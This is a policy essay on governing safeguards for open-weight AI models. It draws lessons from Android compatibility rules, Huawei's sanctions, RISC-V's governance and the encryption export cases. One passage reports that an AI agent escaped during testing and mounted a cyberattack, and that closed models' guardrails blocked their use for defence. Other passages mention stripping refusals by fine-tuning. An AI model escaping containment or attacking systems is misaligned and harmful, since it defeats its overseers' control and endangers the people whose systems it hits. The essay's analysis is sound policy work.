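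Certification would probably give the developer of an open-weight model less power than compatibility tests gave Google. An incompatible phone may fail to run apps, so its maker has a commercial reason to pass. If someone fine-tunes a model to remove its refusals, the applications built on it still work, because the model still takes in and returns text. Whoever holds the model loses nothing by failing a safety test unless customers, insurers or regulators ask for the certificate.

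The developer's brand is easier to control because trademark law protects a name whether or not copyright protects the weights. A host needs to use a well-known model's name to advertise it, and the developer could reserve that name for versions that keep their safeguards. But Cursor sold its Kimi-based models as Composer, and Moonshot's attribution clause suggests that it expects some large users to prefer to omit the Kimi name.

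A company that serves the public may want several of these things, so a developer could bargain with it over safeguards. But someone who wants a model without safeguards for private use needs none of them.

### Safety terms under competition law

The Android ruling concerned phones and search, so we can only infer how it might apply to AI safety. The rule Google broke, Article 102 of the EU's founding treaty, applies only to dominant companies. Qwen's large share of new derivatives does not by itself establish dominance, and people who build on Qwen can switch to another model much more easily than a phone maker could give up the Play Store.

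If a developer did become dominant, it could probably still require partners to keep safeguards on products that use its hosted service or carry its name. The Commission did not object to Google's similar compatibility rules for phones with Google's own apps. The developer would run a much greater legal risk if it withheld its service from any partner that also sold an unapproved derivative made from the public weights. Showing that each safety rule was sensible might not be a sufficient defense. The General Court did not require the Commission to identify which of Google's technical standards caused harm, because the Commission objected to Google imposing them on phones without Google's apps.

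Safety could be a better justification for restricting forks than preventing fragmentation. The General Court dismissed Google's concern for compatibility because it related to phones inside Google's own ecosystem. A model that helps someone write malicious software can harm people who have never dealt with its developer, whether or not the model uses the developer's services. A dominant company may defend a restriction by proving that it is objectively necessary or that its benefits to consumers outweigh the harm to competition. Preventing such misuse might qualify.

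But the developer would have to produce evidence, and its own open release would weaken its case. If anyone can download the weights and remove the safeguards, a ban on partners selling altered versions may prevent little harm. A court could also find that the developer accepted this risk when it chose to publish, which is how the court answered Google's argument about others profiting from Android.

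The 2026 judgment has probably made such terms harder to defend. In *Google Android, the Final Chapter*, Batchelor, Terra and Leshev (2026) expect it to make abuse easier to prove in digital markets, partly because the Commission need not always show that the conduct could exclude an equally efficient competitor. They advise companies to review their distribution terms. A cautious dominant developer might respond by applying its safety terms only to its own hosted service, where it can also see whether customers comply.

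## What Huawei did after losing Google's services

Huawei followed Google's compatibility rules but lost Google's services because the US government intervened. On 16 May 2019 the Commerce Department added Huawei and 68 of its affiliates to the Entity List, which names foreign organisations that nobody may supply with items under US export control without a licence from the department. The Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs the list for the department, gave its reasons in *Addition of Entities to the Entity List* (2019). American prosecutors had charged Huawei with, among other things, supplying US goods, technology and banking services to Iran without permission, and none of the reasons concerned Android. The Bureau would normally refuse applications to supply Huawei. According to Covington's *Commerce Department Adds Huawei and 68 Huawei Affiliates to Entity List* (2019), a law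 firm's note to clients, even ordinary commodity products now needed a licence.

### Which software the listing covered

Google now needed the US government's permission to supply Google Mobile Services for new Huawei phones. US export rules don't cover software that is already public, so Huawei could still download and change AOSP, Android's open code, and sell phones that ran it. But it lost the Play Store, the interfaces in Play Services and help from Google's engineers.

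On 20 May the Bureau of Industry and Security relaxed the rule for 90 days. Its *Temporary General License* (2019) let companies update and otherwise support Huawei handsets, but only models on sale by 16 May. The Bureau renewed the licence several times before it lapsed in August 2020. Because the cutoff applied to models, not individual phones, Huawei could keep making old models with Google's apps. In 2020 it relaunched its year-old P30 Pro as a "New Edition" that still had the Play Store. The Mate 30, launched in September 2019, was its first flagship without Google's apps. Google explained in February 2020 that it could not offer them on new Huawei models, even as downloads.

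### From a fork of Android to a separate system

Huawei first kept Android's open-source code and replaced Google's services. Huawei Mobile Services combined an app store, AppGallery, with substitutes for the interfaces in Google Play Services. Developers had to adapt their apps to these substitutes, and in 2019 Huawei announced a $1 billion fund to encourage them. Huawei still could not offer Gmail or YouTube, because Google owned them and US law stopped Google from supplying them.

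Buyers in mainland China lost very little. Google's app store doesn't operate there, so their phones already relied on other stores and services.

Huawei began work on a replacement for Android before the listing. In March 2019 the head of its phone business told the German newspaper *Die Welt* that the company had a system ready in case it could no longer use Android. Huawei announced HarmonyOS that August and put it on a television first. HarmonyOS reached phones in June 2021, where it still ran Android apps because it included AOSP code. A journalist at Ars Technica who tried a developer version in February 2021 found it was essentially Android 10 under another name. At that stage HarmonyOS on phones was a fork of Android, though Huawei didn't market it as one.

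Huawei also donated the basic code of HarmonyOS in 2020 and 2021 to the OpenAtom Foundation, a Chinese non-profit that Huawei had helped set up. The foundation publishes the code as OpenHarmony. According to Xinhua's *Huawei's homegrown HarmonyOS tops 100 million devices* (2026), more than 14,000 contributors have produced over 120 versions of it for industries such as power, water management and manufacturing. On its own phones, Huawei adds proprietary software and services. Google has much the same arrangement with Android, but Huawei decides who gets the proprietary part of HarmonyOS.

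Huawei broke with Android in October 2024 with HarmonyOS NEXT, which it sells as HarmonyOS 5. Xinhua reported that the system has its own kernel and programming language and uses neither the Linux kernel nor Android's open-source code. Android apps no longer install on it directly, so developers had to write new versions.

Huawei gave up AOSP more than five years after losing Google's services, even though the listing had not taken AOSP away. Its reasons probably included wanting full control of its own product and fearing further restrictions. *China's AI development model in an era of technological deglobalization*, a policy brief by the German research institute MERICS, describes a long-standing worry among Chinese technologists and officials that US export controls would spread to open-source software. The government increased its support for Chinese code-sharing sites and AI programming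 frameworks in anticipation, although MERICS thought such controls on open-source AI software were unlikely.

### Phone sales at home and abroad

The research firm IDC estimated that Huawei shipped about 206 million phones in 2018, including about 105 million in China, and about 241 million in 2019, including about 141 million in China. Shipments abroad were about 100 million in both years, but the 2019 figure combines rapid growth before May with a sharp drop afterward. Huawei's founder, Ren Zhengfei, said in June 2019 that sales abroad had fallen by 40 percent.

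According to Canalys, another research firm, Huawei's shipments abroad fell 27 percent in the second quarter of 2020 from a year earlier, while its shipments in China rose 8 percent. More than 70 percent of its phones now went to Chinese buyers.

Huawei's sales then collapsed in both markets. Omdia, a third research firm, put Huawei's worldwide shipments in 2021 at about 35 million. Many of those phones were sold in China, but even if Huawei had sold all of them abroad, its foreign shipments would have fallen by almost two thirds since 2019. Part of the worldwide drop came from Huawei's sale of its cheaper brand, Honor, in November 2020. Honor had shipped roughly 70 million phones a year, so the sale doesn't account for the remaining fall of about 135 million.

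### Google's services or the chips

A second American measure explains much of that fall. In May 2020 the Bureau of Industry and Security (2020) extended its controls to certain products made outside the United States, if the supplier knew they were going to Huawei. The main target was the supply of advanced processors, which Huawei designed and the Taiwanese company TSMC made with American equipment. TSMC stopped supplying Huawei in mid-September 2020, which limited how many phones Huawei could sell in any market, whatever software they ran.

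The two measures came more than a year apart and affected different markets, so some of their effects can be separated. Losing Google's services could hurt Huawei only abroad, and between May 2019 and September 2020 only its foreign sales fell. The chip restrictions hurt it everywhere, and its sales in China fell only after they took effect. Two other factors may have widened the gap between the markets in 2020. China's shops had reopened after the first wave of the pandemic by that spring, while many in Europe were still closed, and some Chinese customers bought Huawei phones out of patriotism. But the drop abroad that Ren described came before the pandemic.

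Huawei's sales since 2023 are also consistent with this explanation. In August 2023 it returned to 5G phones using a processor made in China, which MERICS cites as evidence that the export controls had significant loopholes. By the second quarter of 2025, IDC ranked Huawei first in China again, with about 18 percent of shipments. It has had no comparable recovery abroad. Scarce processors may have led Huawei to serve its home market first, but its phones still lacked Google's services in 2025, so European customers had the same reason to avoid them as in 2019.

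The case for cutting off services as a means of control is therefore strong. Huawei was the world's second-largest phone maker in 2019, and it had its own processor designs, a large research budget and free use of Android's code. It still lost foreign customers as soon as it lost Google's services, and the billion-dollar fund did not win them back. The chip restrictions then made the loss far larger. Nobody can say how far foreign sales would have fallen from the loss of Google's services alone, because the chip restrictions came before sales had settled.

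### What Google and Washington gave up

On the opposite reading, the cut-off produced an operating system that neither Google nor the US government can control. In November 2026 Huawei announced that more than 100 million phones, tablets and computers were running HarmonyOS 5, 6 or 7, the versions without Android code. Xinhua reports over 12 million registered developers. *Huawei's HarmonyOS powers more than 100m devices* (Liu and Zhang, 2026), an article in the state-run Global Times, quotes Chinese experts who see this as proof that Chinese companies can become self-reliant under sanctions. No American company can now withhold a later version of this system or a service that it depends on, so Google could ask Huawei to adopt a security feature on these phones but could not require it.

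The achievement is real, but the figures need careful reading. In August Huawei expected HarmonyOS 6 alone to pass 100 million devices in the fourth quarter, according to DIGITIMES's *Huawei targets 100 million HarmonyOS 6 devices* (2026). The November count covers three versions, a slightly easier target. Huawei's total of more than 460,000 apps and services also includes much more than full apps written for the system. According to DIGITIMES, just over 100,000 of the more than 400,000 apps that owners of HarmonyOS phones could use in August were native.

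China's industry ministry calls HarmonyOS the world's third-largest mobile operating system (TechNode, *HarmonyOS becomes the world's third-largest mobile operating system, China's MIIT says*, 2026). Android and Apple's iOS have nearly all users, so a system can rank third with relatively few. The only recent estimate of HarmonyOS's share is 7.8 percent of China's market, from an anonymous commentator on the social network Weibo (quoted in Gizchina, *HarmonyOS Hits 100 Million, but the Next Goal Is Harder*, 2026). If 100 million devices are 7.8 percent, the whole market is about 1.3 billion devices, so the estimate seems to describe devices in use rather than yearly sales. It also includes tablets and computers, so it is a poor guide to HarmonyOS's share of phones.

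HarmonyOS has grown almost entirely in China, where buyers never depended on Google's services. As of August 2026, Huawei was still only planning to expand it abroad. Its success therefore shows that a company with a large home market can survive losing customers in a cut-off and eventually stop using the shared code, but not that it can win those customers back. Washington still has some influence over Huawei through chips, but Google has lost its influence over these phones and would not regain it by restoring the Play Store.

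### The distillation charge against Moonshot

American officials are now considering similar measures against Chinese AI developers, partly because of distillation, in which a developer sends many questions to a stronger model and trains its own model on the answers. This is much cheaper than developing the same abilities independently, and the developer needs to query the stronger model but doesn't need its weights.

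On 22 July 2026, six days after Moonshot announced Kimi K3, US officials accused it of distilling the model from Anthropic's Fable 5. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent warned of possible sanctions, according to *As AI grows more powerful, a US-China feud threatens safety efforts*, a Reuters story on CTV News. The Bureau of Industry and Security was already investigating whether companies such as Moonshot had illegal access to American chips. Moonshot did not respond to Reuters. The Chinese government first replied in *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*, denying that Chinese companies had distilled American models but also arguing that distillation was common in both countries. Outsiders can't easily verify the accusation, because the best evidence would be Anthropic's records of who sent which questions.

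The Commerce Department does not appear to have put any developer on the Entity List for distillation by 5 December 2026, though it had the power to do so. The test in the Huawei rule is whether an organisation's activities are contrary to US national security or foreign policy interests, which is broad enough to cover distillation if officials judge it contrary to those interests.

Some developers are on the list for other reasons. In January 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security added Zhipu, now also known as Z.ai, which develops the GLM models. In *Commerce Makes Revisions to the Entity List to Strengthen U.S. National Security* (2025), the Bureau accused ten organisations, including Zhipu and its affiliates, of using AI research to advance China's military modernisation. It added the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, a research institute, that spring.

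A government committee approved adding DeepSeek and more than 100 other Chinese companies to the Entity List, but in June, before the accusation against Moonshot, the administration was holding off to avoid friction with Beijing, according to *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026). A Reuters source said that at least 75 of the companies awaiting publication worked on semiconductors, chipmaking equipment or AI modelling (Freifeld, 2026). *Entity List Additions Cool to Their Slowest Pace Since 2008* (CSIS, 2026) found that the Bureau had made no additions since October 2025.

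The Bureau resumed additions to the Entity List in November 2026, listing the Singapore company Megaspeed and six others over the risk that they would divert advanced chips, as described in Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026). None of the seven is known as a model developer.

Two other American measures are easy to confuse with a listing. According to Arnold & Porter's *China Imposes Export Control and Government Procurement Restrictions on Designated U.S. Companies* (2026), the Pentagon added Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent to its list of "Chinese military companies" on 8 June. That is a separate list with different consequences. In October the Treasury sanctioned five Chinese companies under a law against intellectual-property theft. Those sanctions concerned a former Google engineer accused of stealing trade secrets (ABC News, *Beijing blasts US sanctions on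 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer*, 2026), not distillation.

### Zhipu after its listing

Zhipu's experience gives some idea of how being put on the US trade blacklist affects a model developer. The company predicted little effect on its business because it had "all the core tech it needs", according to Yicai Global's *China's Zhipu AI Says Being on US Trade Blacklist*. Zhipu had every reason to sound confident, but it has kept releasing models, including GLM-5.4 on 23 November 2026, 22 months after the listing.

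Zhipu's next flagship model, GLM-5.5, is late. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) cites an unnamed source who attributes the delay partly to American companies getting better at blocking distillation. The source also said new restrictions on renting American chips abroad could push the release into 2027. If the source is right, Zhipu had been relying on distillation to some extent, and the measures that slowed it took away something it was still using, just as Huawei's foreign phone business had been using Google's services. The listing alone seems to have deprived Zhipu of much less.

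### Copies that people already have

Huawei built on code from Google, an American company. With Kimi K3, the upstream developer is Moonshot, a Chinese company, and many of the people who download, alter and host its model are American. Adding Moonshot to the Entity List would restrict what Americans may send to the company but not what they may receive from it.

An American company that already has K3's weights could therefore keep running and fine-tuning them after a listing. Hugging Face, which is based in New York, used Zhipu's GLM-5.2 in July 2026, a year and a half after Zhipu was added to the Entity List. Reuters reported that Hugging Face used the model to contain a cyberattack by an OpenAI agent that had escaped during testing. Safety guardrails had prevented it from using American closed models for this.

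A listing would affect people in other countries even less. Feng (2026) reported in *Moonshot's Kimi K3 triggers debate over US bans* that a computing platform using Huawei's Ascend processors had already been adapted to run K3. A listing would not make any of these copies safer or require anyone to delete them.

Treasury sanctions could do more. OFAC's *Protecting American Intellectual Property Act of 2022 (PAIPA) Designations* (2026), the official notice of the October measures, prohibits all transactions with the sanctioned companies except importing goods. If the Treasury sanctioned Moonshot in the same way, a large American host could not lawfully make the separate agreement that K3's licence requires. The host would have to stop offering K3 or ignore the licence, but someone running the model privately could continue to do so.

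### Whether listed developers would still cooperate on safety

The Bureau's 2019 rules for Huawei show how a listing can hinder safety work. The temporary licence explicitly permitted telling Huawei about security flaws in its products and working with it on 5G standards. Without such permission, sending a listed company unpublished technical information can require a licence. When the temporary licence ended, the Bureau kept a narrower permission for some security research. Organisations may also be more cautious than the law requires. In late May 2019 the engineering association IEEE stopped Huawei employees from reviewing papers for its journals, then reversed the decision within days after the Commerce Department clarified the rule.

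A similar problem could arise with open weights. Suppose an American researcher discovers an easy way to make K3 give instructions for a cyberattack. The researcher would usually tell Moonshot privately and give it time to respond. If Moonshot were on the Entity List, the researcher might need a licence to do so, but would probably not need one to publish the method, because published information falls outside export control. The law would then discourage the safer way of reporting the flaw. The Bureau could avoid this by including a permission for safety disclosures in any listing, as it did for Huawei.

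A listing could also make a developer less willing to cooperate. MLex's *Addition of China's Zhipu to US entity list to hit international cooperation* (2025) predicted this for Zhipu, and The Wire China's *Freezing China Out of Setting the Rules for AI* (2025) made a similar prediction after the Beijing Academy's listing. There is little evidence so far. In May 2024, Zhipu joined other AI companies in promising to publish a safety framework by February 2025. In March 2025, two months after Zhipu's listing, the research group METR compared the published policies of twelve companies, and Zhipu was not among them. But neither was the French company Mistral, which had made the same promise and was under no sanctions. Zhipu said that it still followed the highest safety standards.

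The committee that runs the list adds a company by majority vote but needs a unanimous vote to remove one. Huawei has been on it for more than seven years. A developer that expected to stay listed whatever it did would gain nothing with the US government by adopting American safety practices, though it might still want them for its customers or its own government. Threatening to list a developer may give the US more influence than listing it, as long as officials say clearly what the developer must do to avoid it. If the charge is past distillation, the developer can change little in response.

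The threatened sanctions might also derail a planned US-China dialogue on AI safety, analysts told Reuters in July. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) argues that agreeing on the same safety measures matters far less than each country getting better at making its own models safe. On that view, China could still make progress without the dialogue, since its developers must pass government safety and content reviews before releasing a model. Those reviews do not cover changes that others make to the model afterwards.

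Reuters reported that Beijing was considering whether to impose a cut-off of its own, restricting foreign access to Chinese models in retaliation. If it did, foreign users who already have K3 would keep their copies, but they might not get Moonshot's next model or any safety improvements that came with it.

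## RISC-V's move to Switzerland and what a neutral body can govern

Huawei lost Google's services because a single American company supplied them and had to obey its government. To try to protect its members from that kind of dependence, the organisation behind the RISC-V instruction set announced in November 2019, six months after Huawei's listing, that it would move its legal home from Delaware to Switzerland. American and Chinese companies still write the standard together. If a body in a neutral country can keep them working on one instruction set, a similar body might be able to hold them to common safety rules for open-weight models. Whether it could depends on what the RISC-V organisation can make its members do.

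### What RISC-V International controls

Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, began work on RISC-V in 2010, and 36 founding members set up a foundation to look after it in 2015. The foundation's Swiss successor, RISC-V International, publishes the specifications and leaves everything built on them to others. Working groups of members draft each extension, an optional set of instructions for a task such as encryption, and the association ratifies the final text. According to *Sustaining Standards Leadership*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS that argues for staying involved, the association has added 68 specifications since the move and has more than 80 working groups.

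The association also decides who may join, and it owns the RISC-V trademark, so it can object if a company sells an incompatible chip under that name.

RISC-V International has no control over chip designs or chips. SiFive, an American company, designs its own RISC-V processors and charges other companies to use the designs, and the association has no say in the price or the customers. It can't take back a specification, because the licences are permanent. If it expelled Huawei, the company would lose its place in the working groups and perhaps the use of the RISC-V name, but it could go on making RISC-V chips from the published documents, including any published later.

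### The move from Delaware

Calista Redmond, then the foundation's chief executive, told Reuters in 2019 that members around the world would feel more comfortable if it were incorporated outside the United States. The board approved the move unanimously, and the Swiss association was formed in March 2020.

RISC-V International denies that any one country, company, government or event prompted the move. It describes a general worry that politics might interrupt members' access to a technology they were investing in for decades. CSIS writes more specifically that the organisation moved to avoid possible breaches of US sanctions against Huawei and other Chinese members. The dates give the denial some support. The foundation first mentioned its plan in December 2018, five months before Huawei's listing, so the listing can't have been the original reason. But the US government had already cut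 off ZTE, another Chinese phone maker, for about three months that year, so members already had reason to see the risk.

RISC-V's move to Switzerland had less legal effect than the announcement suggested, because US export rules apply to American people and technology wherever a standards body has its office. The rules exempt published technology, so an engineer at Alibaba could read a ratified specification without an American licence both before and after the 2020 move. An engineer at Qualcomm in California who wanted to send Huawei an unpublished chip design needed a licence in both periods.

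The move changed the legal position of the body itself. The US government could have ordered a Delaware corporation to drop its Chinese members or stop serving them. It can't give that order to a Swiss association, so it would have to act through the association's American member companies. The association says only that the move reduced uncertainty about future restrictions, and that it did not get around any existing ones. The association also still relies on the Linux Foundation, an American non-profit, for operational, technical and legal support, so an order to the foundation could disrupt the association's work for a while.

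Membership grew from 236 in 2019 to more than 4,600 in 2025, according to CSIS. Some of the new members may have joined because of the move to Switzerland, but the association adopted a more inclusive membership structure at the same time, and the total includes individuals and universities. Chip companies also had a commercial interest in RISC-V, because using the instruction set saved them the licence fees they would have paid to Arm, the British firm whose designs run most phones. Qualcomm has shipped over 650 million RISC-V cores.

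### American rules for standards meetings

US export law did complicate the association's daily work in one respect. The limits on sending Huawei unpublished technical information also applied to anything an American engineer explained in a meeting that Huawei staff attended. TechPowerUp notes that American companies had already met similar obstacles in 5G standards bodies.

The Bureau of Industry and Security responded in June 2020 by allowing such exchanges with Huawei, and in September 2022 it extended the permission to other organisations on the Entity List. The 2022 rule mainly covers less sensitive technology and software, and applies only when people are developing a standard they intend to publish. RISC-V's working groups appear to fit that description. The rule therefore made it easier for Americans to write specifications alongside listed Chinese companies, but it did not permit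 anyone to help those companies design a chip.

### The argument over withdrawal

In November 2023, 18 members of Congress from both parties asked the Commerce Department how it would stop China from dominating RISC-V. They were concerned that American controls on chip technology did not cover it, according to Lincoln Daily News' *US lawmakers press Biden for plans*. In their letter (House China Select Committee, 2023), they wrote that Chinese companies usually depend on Western firms such as Arm and Intel for chip architecture, which governments can require licences for, but that RISC-V allows these companies to develop advanced chips without such a licence. They named Biren, a Chinese AI chipmaker on the Entity List that was reportedly working with RISC-V.

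They also feared that American engineers were passing on expertise through the association. They proposed requiring Americans to get an export licence before working with China on RISC-V or any other instruction set, and pointed out that a 2018 law already let the department require one. The association's move to Switzerland would not avoid this requirement, because it would apply to the engineers and their employers.

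They wrote that China accounted for half of all RISC-V chips shipped in 2022, citing an article by Ni Guangnan, a Chinese academician who promotes the technology. That figure is a poor measure of who can make advanced chips, because most RISC-V chips are small controllers inside other products. Their claim that Chinese firms increasingly dominate the association is partly right. CSIS counts 12 Chinese companies and organisations among the 24 premier members, the top class of membership, and 9 American ones. But the United States has a slight lead on the board and in the membership as a whole.

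CSIS replies that the specification contains no sensitive technology. Companies compete on the chips they design, and they can agree on what an instruction should do without revealing those designs. If American companies had to leave, Chinese and European members would carry on without them. American companies that still wanted to sell RISC-V products would have to follow a standard they no longer helped to write, or support several versions if it split. Some might move their RISC-V work abroad.

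This is a good answer about the published standard, which Chinese companies will have whatever Congress does, but a less complete one about expertise. CSIS says that companies typically don't give away their intellectual property in standards discussions, but an engineer can teach a colleague something useful without handing over a design. It is hard for outsiders to measure how often this happens. Huawei already had excellent processor designers when TSMC stopped making its chips, which suggests that shared expertise matters less than access to factories.

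The Commerce Department told the lawmakers in April 2024 that it was reviewing the risks and looking for suitable action within its powers, according to SCMP's *US is reviewing risks of China's use of open-source RISC-V chip technology*. It added that it would have to avoid harming American companies in the international RISC-V groups. The review does not appear to have led to any restriction on RISC-V itself. The department's most recent rule, which took effect on 19 November 2026, tightens controls on advanced chips, on their design and manufacture, and on data centres that rent them to Chinese companies, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Because these controls are based on what a chip can do and who uses it, a Chinese company is unlikely to escape them by choosing a free instruction set.

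### Why most chip designers stay compatible

Anyone may modify RISC-V, so the association needs other ways to keep it from splitting into incompatible versions. One is to reserve certain instruction codes in the specification for private use and promise never to give them an official meaning. A company can use these codes to add its own instructions without clashing with future official extensions, and its chips can still run everyone else's programs. Only programs that use the private instructions are tied to that company's chips.

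Because extensions are optional, two chips can both follow the specifications exactly and still not run the same program if one has an extension that the other lacks. The association therefore publishes profiles, which list the extensions that a chip of a given type must include. In October 2024, it ratified RVA23, the profile for processors that run full operating systems. A software company can build its program once for RVA23 and expect it to work on every chip that meets the profile.

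Profiles are voluntary, and the association can't fine a company that ignores them. The pressure to comply comes from software. Canonical, which makes the Ubuntu operating system, made the RVA23 profile the minimum for its October 2025 release, although hardly any chips on sale then met it. A chip designer who ignored the profile would have to do without that release or pay somebody to adapt it. Google used contracts to make phone makers pass its compatibility tests, whereas RISC-V's designers mostly comply because an incompatible chip is harder to sell.

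In 2019 Alibaba's chip unit, T-Head, announced the XuanTie C910, a fast processor, without waiting for the association to finish RISC-V's vector extension, which lets one instruction work on many numbers at once. The chip used an early draft of the extension, which the association changed considerably before ratifying it in 2021. Vector programs written for the final standard don't run properly on the C910, and volunteers had to add separate support for T-Head's version to common programming tools.

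In 2024 researchers at CISPA, a German security institute, found a fault in the same part of the processor. It let an ordinary program write anywhere in the computer's memory and so take over the machine. Owners could prevent this only by turning off the vector instructions, which made some programs much slower. The association had no power to recall the chips or make T-Head replace them.

T-Head was probably in a hurry rather than trying to break away, and its later processors use the ratified version. American companies take a similar approach. A spokesperson for Ventana Micro, a Californian chip designer, told CSIS that the aim was to take every new instruction through the association, but that "you can always quickly blaze ahead" with an idea on top of the common base.

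Chinese companies have also built their own institutions around RISC-V. In 2023 nine leading chip designers, including T-Head, formed an alliance to share RISC-V patents and license them to others. A separate industry alliance had grown to 173 companies by the middle of that year. These groups could support a Chinese version of the standard if relations got worse. So far, their members have more to gain from the common standard, because they can use software written for it elsewhere.

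### Safety promises by American and Chinese developers

Open-weight models also share technical standards. Most developers publish weights in a few file formats so that people can load them with existing tools, and a developer who invented a new format would lose users. But a model with its safeguards removed loads just as easily as the original, so any common safety rule has to depend on promises or law.

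The best-known promises made by both American and Chinese AI companies are the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which sixteen companies made at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. The sixteen included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and one Chinese developer, Zhipu. Two more Chinese companies, MiniMax and 01.AI, joined later. Each company promised to decide what level of severe risk was intolerable and to publish a framework explaining how it would stay below that level. Each also promised not to develop or release a model if it could not stay below it.

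On paper, that last promise is stricter than anything RISC-V International asks of its members. But the companies set their own thresholds and judge whether they have met them. No outside body could penalise Zhipu and Mistral when they missed the deadline for publishing a framework. The promises also bind only the companies that made them, not somebody who downloads Zhipu's weights and trains them further.

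Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot make some of the most widely used open models, but they were not among the companies in Seoul. In December 2024, seventeen Chinese companies, including Alibaba and DeepSeek, made comparable commitments through a Chinese industry alliance. Those commitments are also voluntary and include no American company.

*Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025), a study from the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank in Brussels, examines how unevenly developers behave under such promises. It found no common standard for deciding when an advanced model is safe enough for its developer to publish the weights. When the centre compared companies' safety practices in 2024, some had thorough procedures and others had no structured framework. Mistral described a way of filtering users' requests but no further tests of what its models could do. Meta had a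 framework, but it did not require a public assessment of models against it, and Meta published the weights of its most advanced models without one.

Some of these details will have changed since, but the problem Özcan and colleagues identify in them does not depend on any one company. One developer may decide that a model is too dangerous to publish, while another publishes an equally capable one after very little testing. Outsiders can't check whether either followed its own framework. Özcan and colleagues propose matching the degree of openness to the results of a risk assessment, so that a developer would publish a powerful model's weights only if it had credible evidence that it could manage the dangers.

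A neutral body could write the tests for such a scheme, much as RISC-V's members write profiles. It would have much more trouble getting developers to use the tests. An AI developer that skips a safety assessment can release its model sooner, and may win users from a more careful competitor. Even if governments or large customers insisted on an assessment, it would apply to the version the developer submitted, and a fine-tuned copy would need its own.

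### The American and Chinese governments

The United States and China went ahead with plans for a dialogue on AI safety despite their dispute over distillation. During Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington in September 2026, they agreed to set up a dialogue on the technology's risks and benefits and a channel for telling each other about incidents.

*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the official texts side by side. They are almost the same and only a few sentences long. The White House wrote of "super intelligence", President Trump's preferred term, and said that both countries had agreed to use it. The Chinese government's English text uses "AI" throughout, as does Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026).

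Both texts commit the governments to opening the channel and holding another exchange in or by November, but place no duty on any developer, host or user. *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) reports that American officials had proposed an alert system for incidents that threaten national security, but the White House did not define an incident. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) points out that it is also unclear what each side would have to tell the other. These gaps would make it hard to accuse a government of breaking the agreement if it kept quiet about a serious accident.

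The vagueness may be deliberate. Michael Kratsios, the White House's director of science and technology policy, wrote after the summit that dialogue must not "drift toward global governance". A hotline can be useful without detailed rules if both sides want to avoid a misunderstanding. If criminals in a third country removed the safeguards from Kimi K3 and used it to attack hospitals in the United States, American officials might take the Chinese model as a sign of a Chinese attack. A hotline would let them ask Beijing, which could ask Moonshot what it knew about the model's weaknesses. Hospitals in both countries might get an earlier warning, although the criminals would still have their copy of the model.

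Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described a more ambitious programme on 10 November, in which he expected the two countries to exchange good practice on testing advanced models before release, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). For open weights, this could achieve more than an alert, because a developer cannot take back a dangerous model after releasing it. An American method for testing whether a model can help make a biological weapon would be just as useful to a Chinese laboratory deciding whether to publish its own model.

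Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that Trump told NBC both leaders thought it good to have "at least minimum guardrails", but had not discussed what "minimum" meant. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that Bessent said the next day that the leaders had agreed on human involvement in any major military action. That promise would cover the conduct of the two armies and would not affect what a company may publish. Neither leader is known to have offered to make developers test a model before releasing its weights. On the day of the meeting, Trump said that he opposed strong regulation of AI and would not allow it.

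## How US export law came to exempt published code

US export rules exempt most software and technology that is already public, which is why Huawei could go on downloading Android's open code after its listing and Alibaba's engineers can read any ratified RISC-V specification. The US government refused to extend this exemption to encryption software until 2000. Through most of the 1990s, an American who posted encryption code on a public website risked prosecution for exporting a munition without a licence.

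An encryption program scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. American officials feared that foreign armies, terrorists and drug smugglers would use such programs to hide their messages from US intelligence. The State Department therefore controlled encryption under the same regulations as tanks and fighter jets.

### Bernstein and Junger

As a doctoral student at Berkeley, Daniel Bernstein wrote an encryption program called Snuffle. The State Department controlled encryption but not hash functions, which turn an input of any size into a short string of fixed length. Bernstein thought the distinction absurd, and wrote Snuffle to show how easily a hash function could become the core of an encryption system. The code filled fewer than four printed pages. It left out the hash function, so it could not encrypt anything by itself.

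The State Department told Bernstein that he needed a licence to publish his encryption code, an explanation of it in English or his academic paper, according to the Ninth Circuit's *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice* (1999). After he sued in 1995, the department dropped the requirement for the paper. Courts almost never reviewed export decisions, so a constitutional claim was almost the only way to get a court hearing, according to FindLaw's *Controls on Export of Encryption Source Code in Jeopardy* (1999). Bernstein based his claim on the First Amendment's protection of free speech.

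In late 1996 President Clinton moved control of non-military encryption exports to the Commerce Department, whose Export Administration Regulations (EAR) cover civilian goods with military uses. This helped encryption publishers very little at first, because Commerce exempted other software that was already public or available abroad, but not encryption. Posting encryption code online counted as an export unless the person posting it took precautions against foreign downloads. Printed code was exempt, so an American could mail a book of code to Germany but needed a licence to send the same code on a floppy disk. But the government reserved the right to restrict printed code that a machine could easily scan.

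Peter Junger, who taught a course on computers and the law at Case Western Reserve University in Ohio, wanted to post encryption programs on his course website. In July 1997 the Commerce Department told him that four of his five programs were subject to export controls. He could export a chapter of his textbook on paper, but would need a licence to export an electronic copy that contained controlled code.

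A district court ruled for Bernstein, and in May 1999 an appeals panel upheld the ruling by two votes to one. Judge Betty Fletcher's opinion distinguished source code, which people can read, from object code, which a compiler produces from source code for a computer to run. Cryptographers had testified that they use source code to explain their methods to each other, which Fletcher compared to mathematicians' use of equations. Because source code was scientific expression, requiring Bernstein to get official permission before publishing it was a "prior restraint", which American courts rarely allow. Officials had unlimited discretion, they could delay a decision indefinitely by referring it to the President, and no court could review a refusal.

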